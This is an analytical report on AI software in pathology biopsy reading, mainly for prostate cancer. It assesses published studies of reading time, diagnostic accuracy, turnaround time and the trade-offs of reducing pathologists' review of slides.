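# AI in biopsy interpretation: pathologists' workload and the safety of reduced human review

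## How a biopsy is read and where software enters the work

A biopsy is a small sample of tissue that a doctor removes from a patient for examination by a pathologist, a physician who diagnoses disease from tissue and cells. Most diagnoses of solid cancers depend on a biopsy. For more than a century, pathologists have examined thin, stained slices of tissue on glass under a microscope. Many laboratories now scan the glass slides and display the images on a monitor, and software can analyse these images too. Prostate tissue has attracted the most commercial interest. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised a program called Paige Prostate Detect in 2021. *Artificial intelligence in genitourinary pathology* (Patel, Parwani and Satturwar, 2025) dates commercial use in American laboratories from that decision and lists six such products for prostate biopsies.

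Laboratories hope that the software will save pathologists time, but errors may go unnoticed if pathologists look at fewer slides. The time saved and the risk both depend on the stage at which the software is used.

### From needle to report

In a prostate biopsy, a urologist pushes a hollow needle into the gland and withdraws thin cylinders of tissue called cores. A patient typically gives 12 to 18 cores, according to *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* (Saraf, Teng and colleagues, 2026), in which hospital pathologists and Qritive staff tested the company's prostate program. A piece of tissue from one site is a specimen, one stained section is a slide, and everything taken from the patient on that occasion is a case. A case can therefore include a dozen slides or more.

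The cores travel to the laboratory in formalin, which stops them from decaying. A machine replaces the water in the tissue with paraffin wax, usually overnight. A technician sets each core in a block of wax, shaves off sections a few thousandths of a millimetre thick and lays them on glass. The routine stain, haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), then turns cell nuclei blue-purple and most of the rest pink. In a digital laboratory, a scanner photographs the entire slide at high magnification to produce a file called a whole-slide image. These steps generally take at least a day, though they take none of the pathologist's time.

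The pathologist's time on a case starts with examining each core at low magnification, then looking more closely wherever the glands appear small, crowded or misshapen. The pathologist decides whether cancer is present and, if it is, measures how much of the core it occupies and grades it. Grading uses the Gleason patterns, numbered 3 to 5 by how much of their normal structure the glands have lost. The mixture of patterns gives a Gleason score, and from that a Grade Group between 1 (least aggressive) and 5.

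According to Saraf and colleagues, reporting one case can take from 20 minutes to more than an hour. In one study tabulated in *Reducing the workload of medical diagnosis through artificial intelligence* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2025), pathologists needed 4 to 6 minutes to diagnose, grade and measure a slide. At that rate, twelve slides would take 48 to 72 minutes, which fits the upper end of the range Saraf and colleagues give. Benign slides are usually faster because there is nothing to grade or measure. These are the slides that software might remove from pathologists' workload, so removing half the slides would not necessarily halve the time pathologists spend.

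Some cores remain uncertain on H&E. A few small glands may look suspicious without being enough for a diagnosis of cancer, which pathologists call atypical small acinar proliferation (ASAP). The pathologist can then request sections from deeper in the block or immunohistochemistry (IHC), which uses antibodies to stain particular proteins. For the prostate, the usual antibodies mark basal cells, which form a layer around benign glands and are missing around cancerous ones. Ordering the stain takes moments, but it commonly adds a day or more to the wait, and the pathologist then has to reopen the case and refamiliarize themselves with it.

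A second opinion takes a colleague's time and adds to the wait. Pathologists seek one partly because grading is a matter of judgement. Saraf and colleagues cite a central review of 96 prostate biopsies in which the grades agreed completely in only 72% of cases, with most of the disagreement over the line between patterns 3 and 4. The last step is sign-out, when the pathologist authorises the final report.

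Reading time is the time a pathologist spends examining slides. Turnaround time runs from the case's arrival in the laboratory to the authorised report, including any waiting. Reading time is rarely much more than an hour, while turnaround takes days, so faster reading shortens turnaround only where cases queue for a pathologist. It does not speed up wax embedding or staining. A program that triggered IHC orders before the pathologist first looked at the slides could cut a day of waiting but would save hardly any reading time.

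### What scanning changes by itself

Software needs scanned slides, and scanning adds some tasks to the working day and removes others. Technicians must load the scanner, check the images for blur or missing tissue, and rescan the bad ones. But nobody has to carry trays of glass, fetch old slides from the archive or post them to a colleague in another city. Measuring is easier on a screen than through an eyepiece, but pathologists can be slower moving around an image with a mouse than moving glass on a microscope stage, at least until they get used to it. Whether scanning saves work overall depends on the laboratory.

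A hospital that installs scanners and AI software together, then compares the year before with the year after, measures the combined effect of both changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a case takes 30 minutes on glass and 27 minutes on a screen with AI. If the same case takes 33 minutes on a screen without AI, the software has saved six minutes and scanning has added three. If it takes 28, the software has saved one minute and scanning has saved the other two. Separating the two effects requires a comparison that includes scanned slides read without AI.

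Unless Patel and colleagues state otherwise, the percentage savings in their review compare AI with reading that was already digital. This comparison isolates the effect of the software. A laboratory still working on glass slides cannot use the percentages to forecast its own gain, because it would also face the cost and disruption of introducing scanning.

### How a slide becomes a score

Laboratories commonly scan slides at a magnification where each pixel is about 0.25 micrometres wide. A core 15 millimetres long and 1 millimetre wide fills about 240 million pixels, too many for an ordinary neural network to process at once. A typical slide classifier therefore discards the blank glass and cuts the tissue into square tiles. If each tile is 256 by 256 pixels, the core yields roughly 3,700 tiles.

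A neural network converts each tile into a list of numbers, often several hundred or more. Training adjusts the network so that tiles with similar tissue get similar lists. Further software combines the lists into a single score for the slide, commonly between 0 and 1. The simplest method is to score every tile and keep the highest value, because a slide with even one cancerous tile is cancerous, but a single fold or smudge can then cause a false alarm. Many programs instead take a weighted average, using weights set during training so that informative tiles count for more. Such a classifier can learn from whole-slide diagnoses alone, so nobody has to outline the tumour.

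Saraf and colleagues trained a network on about 470,000 annotations, which 27 pathologists made by outlining regions on 2,115 whole-slide images. The network outlines each suspicious area and labels its Gleason pattern. A pathologist can inspect these outlines directly, which is harder to do with a score alone.

To turn a score into a decision, someone has to set a threshold above which a slide counts as "suspicious" and below which it counts as "not suspicious". No threshold separates the two groups perfectly, because the scores of cancers and benign slides overlap. Inflamed benign tissue can score high, and a tiny focus of bland-looking cancer can score low. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1, for example, catches more of the low-scoring cancers, but it also flags every benign slide that scores between 0.1 and 0.5. Each of those goes back to a pathologist, so the software saves less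 work. A better classifier reduces this trade-off but does not eliminate it.

Developers can also bias a program towards flagging through the labels in its training material. Saraf and colleagues did this by having ASAP and high-grade prostatic intraepithelial neoplasia, a precursor lesion, labelled as Gleason pattern 3, as though they were cancer. They had set a practical ceiling of 5% for false positives, but the rate in testing was 7.3%.

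### Counting the errors

That test used 150 slides from several Indian institutions. Two specialists in urological pathology agreed on a diagnosis for each slide, and the study used this as the reference standard, meaning the diagnosis treated as correct. Eleven other pathologists read the same slides without AI, and the study used their majority view.

| | Software | Majority of 11 pathologists |
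|---|---|---|
| Malignant slides called malignant | 109 | 107 |
| Malignant slides called benign (false negatives) | 0 | 2 |
| Benign slides called benign | 38 | 39 |
| Benign slides called malignant (false positives) | 3 | 2 |
| Sensitivity | 109/109 = 100% | 107/109 = 98.2% |
| Specificity | 38/41 = 92.7% | 39/41 = 95.1% |
| Negative predictive value | 38/38 = 100% | 39/41 = 95.1% |

Sensitivity is the share of abnormal items that are flagged as abnormal, and specificity is the share of normal items that are classed as normal. Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of items classed as normal that really are normal. NPV seems to be the most relevant measure for deciding whether to leave slides unread, because the unread slides would be the ones classed as normal.

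The software missed none of the 109 malignant slides, but that result is statistically compatible with a true miss rate of nearly 3%. Of those slides, 38 were Grade Group 5 and only 4 were Grade Group 1, so the set held few of the low-grade cancers that are easiest to mistake for benign tissue. The two specialists also worked from H&E alone, without IHC to settle doubtful glands. Detecting cancer is easier than grading it. The software matched the specialists' Grade Group on only 57 of the 109 malignant slides, and its errors were more often too high than too low. Patel and colleagues give a sensitivity of 97–98% and a specificity of 75–84% for prostate tools in general.

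NPV also depends on how common the disease is, so a high NPV means little unless the share of malignant slides is known. If 200 of 1,000 slides are malignant, a program with 97% sensitivity and 75% specificity passes 600 benign slides and 6 malignant ones, for an NPV of 99.0%. If 700 are malignant, roughly the proportion in the Indian set, the same program passes 225 benign slides and 21 malignant ones, and its NPV drops to 91.5%. If only 1% of slides are malignant, passing every slide without analyzing it gives an NPV of 99%.

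Whether results are counted by slide or by case matters just as much. If a laboratory flags a case whenever any of its slides is flagged, a benign case of twelve slides avoids review only if all twelve pass. At the 92.7% specificity in the table, and if errors were independent, that would happen in about 40% of benign cases; at 75% specificity, it would happen in about 3%. Sensitivity moves in the opposite direction, because the software has four chances to flag a case with cancer in four cores, but only one if the cancer is confined to a single core.

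Slides from one patient share the same tissue quirks and staining, so errors on them are not independent. Misses and false alarms will tend to cluster, so more benign cases would pass without a false alarm, and more cancers would be missed on every slide, than if errors were independent. Counting by case instead of by slide still raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, so reporting sensitivity by case and specificity by slide makes a product look better than using the same count for both. Saraf and colleagues took at most two slides from any biopsy, so their results are slide-level and do not measure performance on whole cases. Even when a case is correctly flagged, a missed slide within it can matter, because treatment depends partly on how many cores contain cancer and on the worst grade among them.

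### Four ways to use the output

The harm from a software false negative depends on who else examines the slide. The second read, in which the pathologist reaches a diagnosis before seeing the AI output, involves the most human review. Any cancer the software misses has already had a full human examination. This arrangement can catch human errors, but it cannot shorten the initial reading, and every disagreement between the pathologist and the software adds minutes.

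In a concurrent read, the software's output is on the screen from the start, often as a coloured overlay on suspicious areas. The pathologist still opens every slide but saves time by going straight to the marked areas, accepting proposed measurements instead of making them, and passing more quickly over unmarked tissue. The risk is in passing quickly over tissue the software has wrongly left unmarked, because a quick pass is a weaker check than a full reading.

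Software can also sort the queue so that pathologists read suspicious cases first. They still eventually read every case, so total reading time stays about the same. Patients whose cancer the software flags get their results sooner than they would under first come, first served, but patients whose cancer it scores low get them later.

In rule-out, the software classes a slide or a case as needing no review, and no pathologist looks at it. This saves the most work per item, but no later reader can catch a false negative. Ruling out single slides is a smaller step than ruling out whole cases, because a pathologist still reviews the patient's flagged slides and may ask for the others. A step beyond rule-out is the automated report, which software issues without a pathologist's sign-out.

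Published research covers these uses unevenly. Jeong and colleagues sorted 51 studies from across medicine by what the software left to the clinician. Of the eight they labeled as pathology, five tested software that supplied supporting material for the clinician's decision, and three tested software that reduced the volume to review, though two of those three did not time anyone. None of the eight fell into the independent diagnosis category, compared with a quarter of all 51 studies. The scheme is limited for this report's purpose because it puts second and concurrent reads in the same class, although they affect a pathologist's day quite differently.

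### The shortage behind the demand

Interest in arrangements with less human review comes largely from staffing concerns. The US Health Resources and Services Administration's (HRSA) *State of the U.S. Health Care Workforce, 2025* (2025) counts 21,911 active pathologists in 2023, of whom 13,035 worked in patient care. HRSA's *Physician Workforce* (2024) projected that supply would meet 80% of demand for pathologists in 2037. The agency's projection a year later was 84% for 2038, according to Becker's *The physician shortage by specialty in 2038*. Both projections show a shortage, but the four-point change between editions calls for a wide margin of error.

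Older claims that the number of American pathologists is declining are even shakier. The College of American Pathologists, in *New Study Reveals Pathologists Workforce Undercounted by Nearly 40%* (2024), found that the Association of American Medical Colleges' physician tables undercounted pathologists by 39%, mostly because they omitted those with subspecialty designations. The College has since said that reports of a shortage or decline based on those tables must be reconsidered. It still sees a problem, because the corrected figures show too few pathologists under 60 to replace those who are older. Training figures also suggest a shortfall. About 600 residents enter the specialty each year, according to the American Society for Clinical Pathology (ASCP, 2025), whereas the College's *Help strengthen the pathology workforce this August* puts the need at 700 to 840 new pathologists a year.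 The College's page is a lobbying appeal, and both organizations have an interest in larger training budgets.

*Review 2026* (IBMS, 2026), which the Institute of Biomedical Science commissioned and Lord Carter of Coles chaired, gives a British vacancy rate of 12% for consultants (senior hospital specialists) in histopathology, the branch of pathology that reads biopsies. Training a replacement takes 8 to 10 years. Fewer than 10% of providers meet their 7- or 10-day turnaround targets for histopathology, and as much as 30% of the work may now go to outside reporters. The review describes AI as promising but not yet proven.

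The Royal College of Pathologists' *Workforce census spotlight 1*, from 2025, covers every branch of pathology. It is based on responses from 31% of the members contacted, so it may over-represent those with a grievance. Of the pathologists who replied, 47% were aged 50 or over and 40% wanted to work fewer hours within five years. Among consultants, 60% worked beyond their contracted hours in a typical week. Departments cope with excess demand mainly through unpaid overtime, followed by outsourcing.

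Respondents to the census also gave their reasons for staying late. The most common was administration connected with clinical duties (19%), followed by the clinical workload itself (17%) and non-clinical work such as appraisals (14%). Even if software sharply cut the time spent reading slides, much of this overtime would remain.

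## Timed reading experiments with and without AI

Researchers usually measure how much time AI software saves with a crossover design, in which the same pathologists read the same slides twice, once unaided and once with the AI output on the screen. A gap between the sessions, known as the washout period, gives the pathologists time to forget the slides. Because the readers and slides don't change, a pathologist's usual speed and a slide's difficulty affect both sessions in much the same way.

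In *LVI-PathNet* (2024), two pathologists looked for lung cancer that had invaded small vessels. They averaged 150 seconds per slide without AI and 122.4 seconds with it, but they read different slides in the two conditions. Some or all of the 18% difference may have arisen because the slides read with AI were easier.

A crossover experiment leaves out much of a pathologist's working day. Readers typically see one slide at a time, without the patient's history or the other cores. Nobody interrupts them, and no patient's treatment depends on their answer. They know whether the AI is switched on, and often that someone is timing them. A pathologist who has to sign the report might spend longer on the areas the software left unmarked, which would make the time saved smaller than in the experiment. Turnaround time has to be measured in live services, such as the three English centres in *An evaluation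 of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (2026).

### The Porto study

In *Artificial intelligence–assisted cancer diagnosis improves the efficiency of pathologists in prostatic biopsies*, Eloy, Marques and colleagues (2023) report an early timed test of a commercial prostate product, run in a fully digital laboratory in Porto. Four general pathologists with two to nine years of practice read 105 biopsies from 41 men, with one slide per biopsy. They first read the slides unaided, in the viewer they used every day. At least two weeks later, they read them again with Paige Prostate, which highlights suspicious areas and proposes a Gleason score and a tumour length. Timing started when the pathologist opened the slide and ended when they had filled in a spreadsheet that stood in for the report.

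| 420 readings in each session | Unaided | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median time, all slides | 139.0 s | 108.5 s |
| Median time, benign slides | 100.5 s | 82.0 s |
| Median time, slides with cancer | 253.5 s | 206.0 s |
| Correct on whether cancer was present | 95.00% | 93.81% |
| Requests for IHC | 193 | 153 |
| Requests for a second opinion | 51 | 31 |
| Reports of ASAP | 34 | 23 |

The median time fell by 22% overall, but by only 18% for benign slides and 19% for slides with cancer. The overall figure can exceed both because the change in a mixed group's median doesn't have to fall between the changes in its subgroups' medians. The lower figures are probably better for planning a laboratory's staffing.

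Accuracy did not improve with the software. In 415 of the 420 pairs of readings, the pathologist gave the same answer about cancer with and without it. According to the study's list of disputed slides, the other five answers all changed from right to wrong, so the software did not correct any pathologist's error about whether cancer was present. Two pathologists had recognised a 1.5-millimetre cancer unaided but no longer called it cancer when they had the software. The other three changes were new diagnoses of cancer on two slides for which the reference standard was ASAP. Five changes on three slides could easily be chance, and the reference standard for such tiny lesions is a matter of opinion.

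*Clinical advantages in providing artificial intelligence-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Eloy, Asaturova and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same laboratory, attributes the lack of improvement to the readers' strong performance without AI. This is plausible, since the four pathologists detected 97% of the cancers unaided.

The 2023 paper treats the drop of about a third in ASAP reports as a possible reduction in uncertainty. Less uncertainty would benefit patients only if the firmer diagnoses were correct. On one of the disputed slides, two pathologists changed their diagnosis from ASAP to cancer after seeing the AI output, although the reference standard was ASAP.

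With AI, requests for IHC fell by 21% and requests for second opinions by 39%. Pathologists did not have to wait for either in the experiment, because the stained slides already existed and a second opinion meant looking up the original report. A pathologist who had to wait a day for the stain might request it less often even without AI.

Every biopsy in the set had needed IHC when the laboratory first reported it, so the set contained many doubtful cases. The software reduced IHC requests by nearly 10 per 100 slides. Even if the same proportional reduction applied in a laboratory that normally orders IHC on one slide in ten, requests there would fall by only about 2 per 100 slides.

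The pathologists accepted everything the software proposed on 89% of benign slides but on only 32% of slides with cancer. One pathologist did so on only 8% of cancer slides. Eloy and colleagues attribute the low rate on cancers mainly to the software's tumour measurements. Users could not edit these, so they had to either accept the software's length or measure the tumour again by hand. A better interface might therefore save more time on cancers even with the same classifier.

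### A larger study of accuracy

A much larger experiment with the same product found a clear gain in accuracy, but it did not time the readers. *Clinical Validation of Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Pathology Diagnosis Demonstrates Significant Gains* (Raciti, Sue and colleagues, 2023) enrolled 18 pathologists to read 610 prostate biopsy slides, and 16 completed the study. For each slide, the pathologists gave an answer, saw the AI output immediately afterwards and answered again. Average sensitivity rose from 88.7% to 96.6%, and specificity from 97.3% to 98.0%.

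This study tested a second read with AI, with no washout period. The pathologists already knew the cases from the first read, so timing the second would not have shown how long a fresh reading with AI takes. The lack of a gap probably does not explain the gain in sensitivity. In an earlier, smaller experiment with a prototype, the same research group left four weeks between readings, and sensitivity rose from 74% to 90%.

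The pathologists had more room to improve than those in Porto. Of the 190 slides with cancer or suspected cancer, 90 contained either intraductal carcinoma, which grows inside existing ducts, or invasive cancer measuring half a millimetre or less. When a patient had several samples with cancer, the researchers chose the one with the least tumour. The pathologists also had no IHC. An ordinary caseload contains more large, obvious cancers, which pathologists seldom miss, so the average gain in sensitivity would be smaller.

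The scoring also affects how to interpret the gain. Pathologists could defer a slide to get more information, such as IHC or a colleague's opinion, and the study counted every deferral as correct. It reports 341 readings that went from incorrect to correct once the pathologist saw the AI output. In 74 of these, the pathologist replaced a wrong diagnosis with the right one. By subtraction, the other 267 went from a wrong diagnosis to a deferral.

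Deferring a cancer instead of calling it benign helps the patient, but it creates work. Raciti and colleagues count 288 readings that went from a deferral to a correct diagnosis as efficiency gains, and 114 that went the other way as efficiency losses. These totals leave out 267 wrong diagnoses that became deferrals and 35 deferrals that became wrong diagnoses. With those included, the software prompted 381 new deferrals and removed 323. It therefore made the readers more accurate without reducing the number of slides that needed further investigation.

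Paige funded the study, helped to design and analyse it, and employed most of its authors, who also held shares in the company. The measurements may still be accurate, but the size of the gain depends on the choice of slides and the scoring rule. Paige had a say in both and a financial interest in a large gain.

### Large amounts of tissue and few cancers

Cancer is fairly common in prostate needle biopsies, because doctors take them from men they already suspect of having it. In a transurethral resection of the prostate (TURP), a surgeon removes tissue through the urethra to relieve a blockage, usually from benign enlargement. The pathologist receives many loose fragments spread over several slides. According to *Generalizability of a biopsy-trained artificial intelligence algorithm to TURP and HoLEP specimens* (2026), any cancer in these fragments may be sparse and subtle, and so easy to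 overlook in a routine review.

Maffei, Ciancia and colleagues (2026, *AI-assisted TURP slide review*) built a program to detect cancer in TURP tissue and tested it with five readers of differing experience. Each reader examined 102 slides unaided, then the same slides with AI after an eight-week gap. Average reading time fell by between 29.4% and 53.8%, depending on the reader. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that AI reduced reading time by an average of 34.5 seconds per slide (95% confidence interval 30 to 39 seconds). At that rate, a resection with ten slides would take nearly six minutes less to read.

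These savings are proportionally larger than the one in Porto, perhaps partly because the work differs. Pathologists spend most of their time on a TURP slide searching benign tissue, and software that points to a suspicious area shortens the search. On a biopsy with cancer, the pathologist still has to grade and measure the tumour after finding it. The less experienced readers saved the most time.

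Errors fell from 24 to 9 across 510 readings in each session, and accuracy rose from 95.3% to 98.2%. These totals combine missed cancers with false alarms, although a false alarm leads to another look or an extra stain, while a missed cancer may go unsuspected for years. Low prevalence also limits how much the experiment can show about misses. If, hypothetically, ten of the 102 slides had contained cancer, the five readers would have had only 50 chances to miss one in each session.

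### Lymph nodes and breast cancer

Pathologists also search lymph nodes for small deposits of cancer that has spread from elsewhere. In *AI for pathologists*, Vazzano, Challa and colleagues (2026) asked five pathologists and a trainee to read 172 lymph node slides three times, two weeks apart. The readers first had only the H&E slides. In the second session they also had a coloured map from a commercial Visiopharm program, and in the third they had IHC instead of the map.

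Average reading time was 54.7 seconds with H&E alone, 42.1 seconds with AI and 26.2 seconds with IHC, so AI reduced reading time by 23% and IHC by 52%. Accuracy was 93.3% both with and without AI and 97.3% with IHC, but the difference from IHC was not statistically significant with so few readers. The timings did not account for the cost of IHC or the wait for the stain.

The team excluded slides with poor staining, dead tissue, scanning or preparation faults, or an uncertain diagnosis. Pathologists are likely to slow down on such slides, and the software is likely to make mistakes on them. The saving on a normal tray of slides may therefore be less than 23%.

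The CONFIDENT-B trial tested AI on sentinel nodes, the first lymph nodes that drain a breast tumour, and timed some of the readings during live hospital work. *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases* (2024) reports that pathologists spent an average of 3 minutes 41 seconds on the H&E slides with AI and 6 minutes 4 seconds without it, even though the AI group had more slides. The two groups contained different patients, so this was not a crossover. The result is encouraging, but it largely reflects how one person works, because 23 of the only 27 timings came from the same pathologist.

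### When AI made reading slower

Evidence from the gut is less favourable. In *Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Digital System for Histologic Classification*, Nasir-Moin, Suriawinata and colleagues (2021) gave 100 slides of colorectal polyps, growths on the lining of the large bowel, to eight qualified pathologists and seven trainees. The readers sorted the polyps into four types, and a polyp's type affects how soon the patient needs another colonoscopy. They used an ordinary microscope in one session and an AI program on a screen in the other, at least 12 weeks apart.

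Reading a slide took an average of 13.0 seconds with the microscope and 21.7 seconds with AI, about two-thirds longer. The two specialists in gut pathology slowed down most, from 7.6 to 19.5 seconds. They could recognise a polyp at a glance through the microscope, so AI could save them little time.

The experiment did not test reading scanned slides without AI, so the slowdown could have come from the screen, the software or both. The Porto and lymph node studies compared reading scanned slides with and without AI.

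Lack of practice explains part of the difference. The average time per slide fell from 28.9 seconds for the first 20 slides to 16.5 seconds for the last 20 with the AI system, while it fell from 14.5 to 11.7 seconds with the microscope. Reading with AI was still 4.8 seconds slower per slide at the end, and 100 slides are too few to tell whether the gap would have closed.

The extra time came with higher accuracy, which rose from 73.9% to 80.8%, though the software alone scored 87.0%. On the 13 slides that the software misclassified, the pathologists' accuracy was 6.7 percentage points lower with AI than with the microscope, but this difference could be due to chance.

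In a smaller study of early stomach cancers, *Development and application of deep learning-based diagnostics for pathologic diagnosis* (2025), three pathologists read ten specimens unaided and then with AI. One pathologist's accuracy in detecting invasion of the deeper stomach wall rose from 85.7% to 100%, while another's fell from 100% to 85.7%. The paper concludes that the system supported accurate diagnosis and reduced the time required. However, a test this small can establish little, because a single changed answer can greatly alter a reader's measured accuracy.

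### The order of the sessions

Nasir-Moin and colleagues randomly assigned readers to start with either the microscope or the AI system, so any benefit from having done the task before was split almost evenly between the two conditions. In the Porto, TURP and lymph node studies, the unaided session always came first, so any gain in speed in the second session, whatever the cause, made the software look better.

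Practice can make readers much faster. The polyp readers became 19% faster over 100 slides with the microscope alone, about the size of the saving in Porto. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because readers can speed up within both sessions of an experiment, and only the gain that carries over to the second session distorts the result. Some of it probably does carry over, because a pathologist who has filled in the same spreadsheet 105 times will be quicker with it two weeks later, even after forgetting every slide.

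Pathologists may also remember slides from an earlier reading. Two weeks between readings may be enough to forget a typical benign core but not an unusual tumour, so the eight-week gap in the TURP study and the 12-week gap in the polyp study offer more protection.

The Porto experiment also had a bias in the opposite direction. The pathologists had used their usual viewer for two years and switched to an unfamiliar one for the AI session, which may have slowed them. It isn't possible to tell which effect was larger. Randomising the order of the sessions would have controlled for practice, and using the same viewer in both would have avoided the software change.

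The TURP result is harder to attribute to practice, because even the reader who gained least saved 29% of their reading time. Practice could account for a substantial part of the smaller savings in biopsies and lymph nodes.

### From reading time to working time

The percentage of time saved on a whole case is the percentage saved on slide reading multiplied by reading's share of the pathologist's time. If, for illustration, reading takes up 60% of the time spent on a case, a 22% saving in reading saves 0.60 × 0.22, or about 13%, of the total. On a 40-minute case, reading falls from 24 minutes to just under 19, the other 16 minutes stay the same, and the pathologist saves a little over five minutes.

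Under the same assumption, the range in the TURP study amounts to a time saving of 18% to 32% per case. If reading takes two-thirds longer, as it did for polyps, the whole case takes 40% longer. Even software that reduced reading time to zero could save no more than 60% of the time per case.

Casework is also only part of a pathologist's job. If it takes up three-quarters of the working day, the 13% saving per case frees about 10% of the day. The other work includes administration, which was the most common reason for staying late in the British workforce census.

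The 60% share has to cover the same activities that were timed. The Porto timings included filling in the spreadsheet, so the share should also include some of the reporting work. A laboratory that counted only the time spent looking at tissue would be multiplying two figures that cover different activities.

Software can also add or remove work that the timings left out. If opening the AI results and dealing with disagreements added one minute to the 40-minute case, the saving would drop from 13% to about 11%. Fewer IHC requests would increase the saving, because the pathologist would have fewer cases to reopen the next day.

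## Measurements before and after hospitals adopted AI

A hospital that has adopted AI can compare its records from before and after the change. Unlike timed experiments, these records cover whole cases, including waiting, extra stains and second opinions. But hospitals also change in other ways over a year or two, as staff come and go and backlogs grow or shrink. If turnaround time falls after a hospital adopts AI, the records alone can't show how much of the fall the software caused.

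Articulate Pro, the most detailed comparison discussed here, evaluated Paige Prostate at NHS hospitals in Oxford, Coventry and Bristol. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*, published in May 2026, gives the results for 1,613 cases, or about 14,000 H&E slides. All 11 participating pathologists specialised in urological pathology.

### Four phases at three hospitals

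The hospitals introduced the software in stages over about two years from June 2022. In phase 1, pathologists reported biopsies as usual, without AI. Phase 2 was a small pilot to familiarise them with the system. In phase 3, the AI was used as a second read, so the pathologist completed the diagnosis, including any IHC or second opinion, and locked it in the study's database before opening the AI output. Phase 4 was a concurrent read, with the AI output available while the pathologist made the diagnosis.

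| Cases | Site A | Site B | Site C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1: no AI | 303 | 136 | 125 |
| Phase 2: pilot | 25 | 13 | 10 |
| Phase 3: second read | 250 | 136 | 11 |
| Phase 4: concurrent read | 336 | 157 | 111 |

Pathologists used AI in 1,049 of the cases. The researchers labelled the hospitals A, B and C in random order to keep them anonymous. They did not randomly assign patients to have their biopsies reported with or without AI, so other changes between phases 1 and 4 could have affected the comparison. The switch from glass to scanned slides was not one of them, because all three hospitals already reported prostate biopsies from scanned slides.

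A government award paid for the study. Two of its authors worked for Paige, and a third is a director of another pathology software company. Paige helped design the study and write the paper but, according to the paper, took no part in analysing the data.

### Diagnoses that changed after the second read

Phase 3 gives the best evidence about diagnosis, because the pathologists had to commit to a diagnosis before they saw the software's. At sites A and B, 21 of 386 final reports (5.4%) differed from the pathologist's first version. The Grade Group changed in 19 of them, rising in 12 and falling in seven. The other two changed from benign, one to cancer and one to ASAP.

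Adjudication, meaning IHC or a second pathologist's opinion, also influenced these changes. The protocol usually required it when the software disagreed with the first pathologist in a way that could alter the overall diagnosis or grade. The second pathologist could see the first pathologist's answer and the software's. The final grade matched the software's in nine of the 19 grade changes. For two of the other ten patients, the software had proposed a higher grade than the first pathologist, but the final grade was lower. For another, the software had agreed with the first pathologist, and the grade changed only after a colleague reviewed the case.

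The software therefore often contributed by prompting pathologists to look at the case again. Grading varies between pathologists, so some grades would probably have changed if colleagues had reviewed a similar number of cases without AI. The study had no such comparison group.

Panels that included pathologists and cancer clinicians judged that five of the changes (1.3% of the 386 cases) could have affected the patient's management. Three were changes of grade:

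- A lower grade made active surveillance possible, in which doctors monitor a cancer instead of treating it at once. The patient chose treatment anyway.
- A higher grade ruled out active surveillance for another patient, who had surgery.
- A higher grade made treatment more likely than watchful waiting for a third.

The patient whose diagnosis changed to ASAP continued with blood tests, but with a lower threshold for another biopsy. The patient newly diagnosed with Grade Group 1 cancer began active surveillance.

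That new cancer is weaker evidence for the software than it first appears. The pathologist had already seen the tiny focus, thought it was probably benign and considered ordering an IHC stain to make sure. They held off because they expected the software to flag the focus, which it did. Without the software, they would have ordered the stain. Knowing that an AI check would follow had changed the supposedly unaided diagnosis.

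The same knowledge could have made other pathologists more cautious. At site A, 9.2% of cases in phase 3 had a final diagnosis of ASAP, compared with 6% in phase 1 and 3.9% in phase 4. The paper suggests that pathologists may have overthought cases in phase 3 to avoid being contradicted by the software, although the variation could also be random.

### The work that the second read added

The protocol required adjudication, by an extra stain or opinion, in 142 of the 386 cases, and pathologists chose it in 16 more. Together, these adjudications made up 41% of cases and led to changes in 21 reports. That is about 7.5 adjudications per changed report, and about 32 for each change that might have affected the patient's management.

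The software and the pathologist often disagreed about grade. They gave the same Grade Group in 117 of 183 cancers at site A and 50 of 98 at site B. There would have been more adjudications, but the researchers exempted disagreements between Grade Groups 4 and 5 because the distinction rarely changes a patient's immediate treatment.

The researchers ended the second-read phase at site C after 11 cases and moved on to phase 4, because the detailed data entry and mandatory adjudication took too much time. Much of the data entry was for the research and would not be needed in routine use, but adjudication would remain unless a laboratory decided to ignore more of the disagreements. A second read adopted as a safety measure is therefore likely to take staff time, although Articulate Pro did not measure how much.

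### Turnaround time

The researchers compared turnaround in phases 1 and 4 and adjusted the differences for the mix of diagnoses.

| Mean turnaround | Phase 1, no AI | Phase 4, with AI | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 163.4 h | 130.6 h | −30.1 h (−40.7 to −19.5) |
| Site B | 134.4 h | 140.1 h | +6.4 h (−7.8 to +20.6) |
| Site C | 302.7 h | 274.3 h | −28.9 h (−61.1 to +3.4) |

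Only site A had a statistically significant change, and all four of its pathologists became faster. Turnaround times fell almost as much at site C, but it had fewer cases and its times varied more, so the result is also compatible with no change. Two of the four pathologists at site C in phase 4 had not taken part in phase 1.

At Site B, a second pathologist reports every case before the meeting where specialists decide on treatment. The meeting date largely determines when the report is finished, so faster reading may not shorten turnaround at all. Site A issued reports as they became ready. It also had the closest integration, with pathologists opening the AI results directly from the laboratory's information system. They had used the software on more cases than pathologists at the other sites.

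It is unclear how the software could have saved more than a day at site A. About 25 of the 30 hours saved came after the case had reached the pathologist, and the other five came earlier, at a stage the software could hardly have affected. Faster reading does not seem to explain the saving. Before the study, pathologists estimated that they reported 11 to 30 prostate biopsies a month. If AI saved five minutes on each, a pathologist would gain about one to two and a half hours a month, which is probably too little to clear a backlog.

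Fewer requests for IHC would explain some of the fall in turnaround time. Site A ordered it in about 15 fewer cases per 100. If each request added two days to a case, this drop would cut the average turnaround by about seven hours. Each request would have to add about a week to explain the full 25 hours, so most of the reduction must have come from something else. Pathologists may have picked up prostate cases sooner or had less other work, but the study can't separate such effects from those of the software.

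Deman, Broeckx and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison outside a university hospital, at the Antwerp hospital group ZAS. *Practical implementation of AI in a non‐academic, non‐commercial Pathology laboratory* compares 528 prostate cases from 2023 with 526 from 2024, after the laboratory had introduced Ibex's Galen Prostate program. The laboratory was fully digital in both years. Turnaround, counted from the assignment of a scanned case to a pathologist, rose by about 7 hours in the first quarter, from 1.65 days in 2023 to 1.94 in 2024. Over the remaining months, it fell by about 9 hours, from 2.09 days in 2023 to 1.71 in 2024.

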